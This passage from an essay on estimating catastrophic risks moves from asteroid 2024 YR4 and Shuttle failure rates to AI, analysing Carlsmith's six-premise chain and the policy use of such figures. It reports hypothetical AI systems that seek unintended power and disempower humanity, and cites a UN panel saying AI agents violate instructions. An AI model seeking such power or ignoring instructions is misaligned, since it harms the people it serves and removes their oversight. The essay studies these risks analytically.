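The size of this error depended on how new the technology was. Early in the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rocket programme, the total failure rate was about ten times what the known risks accounted for. For the American Atlas rocket, it was about three times. For Delta, which engineers developed from an older rocket after finding most of its faults, the two rates were almost the same. Risk calculations for a new technology are therefore likely to miss more than those for an old one, but these cases suggest a correction of only three to ten times. The managers' figure for the Shuttle was too low by a much larger factor than unlisted dangers alone can explain, and the managers had also ignored the rocket record.

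### An asteroid at 3%

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was perhaps 40 to 90 metres across. NASA's estimates of the probability went up for weeks and then collapsed within days:

| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
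| Later in February | 0.004% |

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes 3.1% as the highest impact probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The asteroid's path hardly changed while astronomers were revising the probability. Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency (ESA) explained in CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032 go up* that the probability could rise without any real change.

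Astronomers can't measure an asteroid's orbit perfectly, so they calculate a region where it might be on the day of the possible impact. More observations shrink this region. While the Earth is still inside, it "fills up a larger fraction" of what remains (ESA, 2025), so the probability of impact rises. Once the region has shrunk enough that the Earth falls outside it, the probability drops to almost nothing.

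In a simplified example, the region is a strip 100 Earths long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so the probability of impact is 1%. New observations will cut the strip to a third of its length. There is a one-in-three chance that the Earth will still be inside, which would raise the probability to 3%, and a two-in-three chance that it will be outside, which would lower it to zero. The average of these results, weighted by their chances, is 1%, the same as before.

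If the probability rises to 3%, astronomers should be 97% confident that it will eventually fall to zero rather than go to 100%. But they can't lower it in advance, because the small chance of a very large rise exactly balances the large chance of a small fall. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides dated 4 February, Farnocchia (2025) simulated how the estimate might change before the asteroid faded from view in April. The estimate would probably drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it could exceed 20%.

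The probability of the asteroid hitting the Moon in 2032 then followed the same pattern. It was 1.7% in February 2025 and later rose to 4.3%. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) calculated that it will miss the Moon by 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. NASA (2026) attributed the change to better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path".

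The 3.1% therefore measured what astronomers knew. If the orbit was already nearly settled, the physical chance of impact was close to zero on the day NASA published its highest figure, but 3.1% was still the right credence for someone with those observations. Like the covered coin, the case is a good example for the Bayesian view. It also comes close to what Jaynes wanted, which was for people with the same information to reach the same probability. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the probability separately. Their results differed at first because they weighted the observations differently, but agreed closely after the centres compared methods for a few days in January.

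A frequentist can correctly reply that the number was trustworthy because measurement errors have known frequencies. Those frequencies also made such close agreement possible, but nobody has comparable error rates for the evidence about AI.

As with any forecast of an unlikely event, the miss is only weak evidence of whether 3.1% was a good estimate. A better check is how often astronomers issue such warnings. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years. If about one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% probability goes on to hit, a 1% warning should come about once in 50 years. If astronomers found nearly all such asteroids and issued these warnings every five years, they would be exaggerating the risk, and people could discover this without waiting for an impact.

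### When the argument may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The two terms are:

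- if the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a billion
- if it is flawed: 0.0001 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure of 1 in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so calculating the report's figure more carefully would make no practical difference to the reader. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of just over 1 in a million.

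Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though such errors can be fatal. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

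Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of failing, which is over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't. The researchers repaired the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

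*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would cause a disaster. A probability that small shows only that a disaster is practically impossible if the physicist's argument is right. The reader's credence in a disaster therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong, and on how likely a disaster would be if it were.

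The second of these is the weak point of the correction. If an argument for safety fails, its conclusion may still be true for other reasons, so the reader should fall back on whatever they would have believed without the argument. For colliders, hardly anyone knows what that would be. Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk under a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming this without a further argument would be overly bold. A critic could answer that most frightening stories about new experiments are false, and that 0.15% is already a generous estimate. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that they need to argue about the risk if the safety argument is flawed. It also shows why several independent arguments for safety are worth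 more than a single argument that gives a lower probability of disaster.

The Shuttle managers had a much better figure available, Feynman's 1 in 50 for mature rockets. A manager who accepted a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and used 1 in 50 in that case, would have estimated the risk of failure at about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters mostly for extreme probabilities. It barely changes a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe, but it can greatly raise an estimate of one in a million. It also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 99%, and a reader thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The reader's credence in catastrophe should then be about 80%.

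### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known calculation for AI. He divided one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
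| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power but looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the subject, notes that Carlsmith later raised his overall figure from about 5% to about 10% without saying which premises had changed. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the result.

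One reason people distrust long chains of probabilities is that the result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. At 80% a stage, the answer would have been 26%, and at 90% it would have been 53%.

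Silver probably erred by treating the stages as nearly independent. A candidate who has survived five of them is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so the sixth probability should be well above 50%. People find it hard to imagine fully that every earlier step has already happened, and they are reluctant to write 95% or 98% several times in a row. Both habits make the product too low, an error Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy.

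The bias lowers the estimate for whichever outcome needs the chain. Someone could list six things that all have to go right for humanity to keep control of AI, give each 50%, and conclude that the chance of survival is 2%. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% covers only one kind of AI disaster, so his total for all kinds should be higher. A chain can also leave out obstacles, such as governments stepping in after an early accident. The later probabilities will then be too high unless the forecaster has allowed for those obstacles.

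Splitting the question into steps is still useful because it shows where people disagree, which the final probabilities alone don't. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* put a similar set of six steps to 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Multiplying the average answers gave 19% for the whole group and 30% for the experts. More than half of the difference came from one step, whether AI that was already doing damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts' average for that step was 76%, against 57% for the whole group. Using the experts' figure for that step alone would raise the group's result from 19% to 25%.

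### Uncertainty within each step

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues mainly that multiplying averages hides how uncertain each step is. The essay ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the answers together. The risk came out below 3% in about half of the simulations and at 50% or more in about one in twenty. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100%. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results.

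An example with two steps shows what is right about this and what isn't. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and a forecaster thinks the two values equally likely. There are four equally likely combinations:

| First step | Second step | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The forecaster's credence in disaster should be the ordinary average of the four risks, 25%, even though three of them are below 10% and their geometric mean is 9%. The ordinary average was also the right credence for the forecaster who couldn't tell whether a risk was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Multiplying the average probability of each step, 50% × 50%, also gives 25%, so uncertainty within the steps doesn't lower the credence as long as the steps are independent.

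The same is true of the essay's simulations, whose ordinary average stayed near the contest organisers' own estimate of 15%. The 1.6% is a poor estimate of how likely the disaster is. The essay makes a better case that the real risk is probably either much lower or much higher than the average, and that finding out which is worth a lot of effort.

The steps probably aren't independent either. If AI turns out to be hard to make safe, it may also be hard to stop. In the two-step example, if both steps have the same probability, either 10% or 90%, the risk is 1% or 81% and the average rises from 25% to 41%. A person who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next, but the simulations remove this connection by picking each step's answer from a different respondent.

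### Looking for failure rates in AI

Reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, while Carlsmith had to supply every number by judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the ones NASA received before the Challenger accident, calls this a difference of degree. It argues that there were no large statistical trials for the Shuttle, and that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed numbers from experts. The point about experts' numbers is fair, but the point about trials overlooks the 2,900 rocket flights, which were enough to show that the NASA managers' figure was absurd. No similar record exists for AI that could overpower people.

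*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. But extending a trend from small disasters to extinction is unreliable even with much better data. In *Eight reasons*, titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks falls off regularly as the death toll rises, and extends the trend line to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years, but a very slight bend in the line would make that chance a thousand times smaller. Doing the same with deaths from AI would probably give a tiny number too, but only for the AI that exists now. AI incidents may be more useful as signs that a system isn't behaving as its designers expected, which is how the eroded O-rings should have been treated.

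In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a recent risk analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) avoid giving an overall figure. They trace how a failure could spread, how attempts to stop it could fail, and why people might not recover afterwards. They express the danger as the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate the gap. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that strong evidence for one doesn't carry over to the rest.

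That warning about how to read the past year's progress is sensible, and it applies most directly to Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build such systems. Someone who now regards that premise as certain and keeps his other five figures gets 8% instead of 5%.

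## What a decision needs from a probability

A government needs to know whether the risk of catastrophe from AI is high enough to justify a particular measure. It doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 8% if it would do the same thing in either case. For most measures there is a break-even probability, at which the expected benefit equals the cost.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a disaster, and the disaster would cause a loss of L. If the probability of the disaster is p, the measure lowers it by rp and so prevents an expected loss of rpL. It is worth its cost when:

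rpL > C, or p > C/(rL)

If the measure costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of a 1,000-unit loss by a tenth, the break-even probability is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%.

The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 fall on either side of this threshold. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.38 units, which is less than it costs. At the AI experts' 3%, it prevents an expected loss of 3 units, which is more. Two people who held these two forecasts but agreed about everything else would therefore make opposite choices.

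But they would agree about many other measures. If the measure removed half the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.2% and both would accept it. If it still removed a tenth but cost 5 units, the break-even probability would be 5% and both would refuse. Their disagreement about the risk affects the decision only when the break-even probability lies between their estimates.

The two groups will often agree on cheap measures. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a 0.38% risk of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and reducing that risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives on average. Most governments would pay a great deal for that. The two groups are more likely to disagree about something like halting AI development, which would mean giving up large benefits.

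How much a measure would reduce a risk is often as uncertain as the risk itself. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that cost-effective precautions would make harm from AI less severe. Even with those precautions, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities above 10%.

A measure can also increase the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it removes a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds a tenth. On average it removes 2% of the risk, so the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5%, and the median AI expert should now refuse it too. If the two chances were equal, the measure wouldn't be worth its cost at any probability of catastrophe.

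### Choosing with a range

Someone with an imprecise credence might say only that the risk is between 0.38% and 3%. The table shows the average gain from each of three made-up measures, after subtracting its cost, if the loss is again 1,000 units.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Net gain at 0.38% | Net gain at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.1 | 5% | +0.09 | +1.4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 10% | −0.62 | +2 |
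| Drastic | 20 | 80% | −17 | +4 |

One rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Every option's expected loss is greatest when the risk is 3%. At that risk, the expected loss including the cost of the measure is 30 units for doing nothing, 28.6 for the cheap measure, 28 for the moderate one and 26 for the drastic one, so the drastic measure is best under this rule.

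If 0.38% was the better estimate, the cautious person spends 20 units to prevent an expected loss of only 3. They are in effect treating the risk as 3% and ignoring the rest of the range. Anyone who persuades them to raise the top of the range can change their decision, even if very little evidence supports the new figure.

However, the rule doesn't always favour restrictions. If the drastic measure might increase the risk by a tenth instead of reducing it, its worst expected loss would be 20 + 33 = 53 units, and the person should reject it. The result also changes if they compare the worst possible outcomes instead of the worst expected losses. Extinction remains possible with all three measures, so they would do nothing, which at least saves the cost.

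Another approach is to look for measures that do reasonably well across the whole range. Only the cheap measure produces a gain at both ends. Someone who weighted the two ends equally, and so used a single probability of 1.69%, would also narrowly prefer it to the moderate measure. But it leaves 95% of the risk in place, and if the risk is 3% it gains 2.6 units less than the drastic measure. The case for it also depends heavily on the bottom of the range. If the range started at one in a million, even the cheap measure would not produce a gain there, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.00005 units.

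A person with a wide range of probabilities can also try to narrow it before acting. Suppose the only choice is between the drastic measure and doing nothing, and 0.38% and 3% seem equally likely to be right. Acting now loses 6.5 units on average. If research could first show which figure was right, the person would act only if it was 3% and would gain 2 units on average, so the research would be worth up to 2 units. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

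But research helps only if its answer comes in time to act on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. If there is a 50% chance that the answer comes too late, the research in the example is worth only 1 unit.

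### Reasons that a government owes

These calculations treat a government like someone spending their own money. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to them, whereas someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give reasons, because other people are free to ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't impose such restrictions on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The companies and users who would lose by it could fairly ask for the reason, and a forecasting panel's median estimate of 3% would be a poor answer.

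This argument would apply even if 3% were an excellent estimate, because it is about what the government can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They think governments should ignore surveys that only ask many researchers for a number and report the combined figure. They also cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two identical probabilities can call for different decisions. It matters whether an estimate is well grounded in evidence and whether reasonable people's estimates are close together. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on both.

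Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. If a measure has other benefits worth B, it is worth its cost when rpL + B > C. When B alone is greater than C, the measure is worth its cost even at a probability of zero, so people can support it without agreeing about extinction. Better protection for hospital computers is an example, since criminals already attack them. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute includes such measures in a broader programme of resilience, along with protecting democratic institutions and developing the skills needed for defence.

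These are good policies, but they may not be enough. A commenter on the first essay agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. Protecting hospital computers might do very little about a 10% risk of extinction. In the later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the "median outcome" and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. But the median outcome is survival whether the risk is 0.01% or 40%. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that what matters is whether AI might be more transformative than any earlier technology, and she thinks it might.

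The same reader objected that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it isn't clear that leaving AI development unrestricted is right either. Refusing to act also relies on a judgment of likelihood. A government that rejects the 1-unit measure is acting as if the risk is below 1%, unless it doubts the measure would work or has another reason to refuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that legitimacy is such a reason. A jury may think a defendant is probably guilty but still have to acquit him because the prosecution hasn't proved its case. This answer is fair up to a point, but governments don't demand that much proof for every restriction. They may quarantine travellers at the start of an epidemic, when doctors still disagree about how deadly the disease is, because many people could die if they wait.

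The people exposed to a danger can also demand reasons. If some reasonable people think a company's system has a 3% chance of killing them, a government that lets the company build it is relying on a belief that they can reject, that the system is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours inaction only if state restrictions need a stronger justification than risks imposed by private companies. Many people believe they do, but this is a moral view that forecasts cannot confirm or refute.

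### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The greater the possible loss, the lower the break-even probability. Some people count extinction as far worse than 8 billion deaths, because it would also prevent future people from being born. Suppose this makes the loss 10¹⁵ units instead of 1,000. The measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is then worth taking at any probability above 1 in 100 trillion.

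Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up on earth. In a similar puzzle, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if someone gives it a probability of 1 in 100 trillion, the expected number of deaths is still 10 billion. Yet it seems absurd that they should pay.

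One problem with paying is that equally unlikely stories support refusing. Perhaps another magician will kill even more people if the stranger gets the money. Nobody has evidence precise enough to show which of two such stories is more probable. Pascal's wager has the same problem, because a different god might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward.

A simpler solution is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, but many small risks can add up to one well above it. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000. It would ignore each of 1,000 independent one-in-a-million risks, although the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 1,000. Another solution is to limit how bad any outcome can count as being. That stops the stranger from winning the argument by threatening more people, but beyond a certain point, extra deaths would hardly matter.

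The estimates of AI risk in the 2022 tournament mostly don't raise this problem. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, which amounts to 30 million expected deaths among people now alive. A 1% risk would also be too large to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the basis for that figure, but they accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic policies, which is why they insist that such estimates need a sound method behind them.

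*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also avoids tiny probabilities. It argues for urgent research and precautions if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity couldn't be confident of surviving. That is a much weaker condition than a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who thought there was a 4% chance of such technology, and a 90% chance that humanity would survive it, would put the risk of extinction from it at 0.4%. The superforecasters' low median is therefore compatible with the post's conclusion. The post leaves open how costly the precautions should be.

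The problem does return for small projects. If a research grant lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would save, on average, eight of the people alive today, which might make it a bargain. But it would be very hard to tell that grant from one that raised the risk by the same amount.

### What official bodies publish

Governments regularly have to describe risks that have no frequency. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives US intelligence analysts seven bands of likelihood. The lowest, "almost no chance" or "remote", runs from 1% to 5%, and the highest, "almost certain", from 95% to 99%. The AI experts' 3% would be "remote", which might lead a reader to dismiss the risk even though the 1-unit measure was worth taking. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below the lowest band.

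The standards partly make up for this. When an unlikely event could have a large impact, analysts should consider alternative explanations and name the signs that would change their assessment. They must also report separately how likely something is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. This lets them distinguish a well-tested coin from an unknown one, although they would give both a 50% chance of landing heads. In practice, according to the National Intelligence University, the rules didn't define the levels of confidence, and agencies used them inconsistently. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had worked on used the official scale.

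The British scale covers low probabilities better. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes five bands, ranging from below 0.2% to above 25%. The percentages are probabilities within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for attacks, because threats from people change faster. A future pandemic caused by an unknown disease falls in the 5% to 25% band. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that departments arrive at these figures using data, models and expert analysis.

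Extinction from AI would fit badly into this register. If we spread the tournament's medians evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the risk in any five years is about 0.02% for superforecasters and 0.19% for AI experts. Both figures fall in the lowest band, so the register would not show the disagreement that decided the first example. A five-year estimate is also a poor measure of a danger that most forecasters expect to grow. And the register uses "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which leave out highly unlikely extremes.

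The British government instead treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually causes harm and can make emergencies worse. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) covers 26 such risks. It describes probability-based assessments as less effective for these risks, and uses workshops and scenarios about possible futures. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis said that the science department's AI risk register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but he gave no probability for them.

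Scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses and planning a response. The British government also keeps stockpiles and emergency teams that would help in many disasters, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But judging whether an expensive measure against one particular disaster is worth its cost also requires a probability for that disaster.

The international reports on AI don't supply that probability either. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and report that some experts consider outcomes such as extinction plausible and others don't. They divide the question into whether AI systems will be able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will use them in settings that give them the opportunity. The United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, writes that there are "no scientific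 guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Both are reasons for concern, but the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a risk of 0.01% or 50%.

A large panel whose members disagree can reasonably decline to publish a single figure. But Bengio and colleagues also say it is hard to decide when an AI model is likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory, which is a question about a break-even probability. A panel could ask its members whether they think the risk is above 1%, and report how many said yes. A member who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 25% would both say yes.
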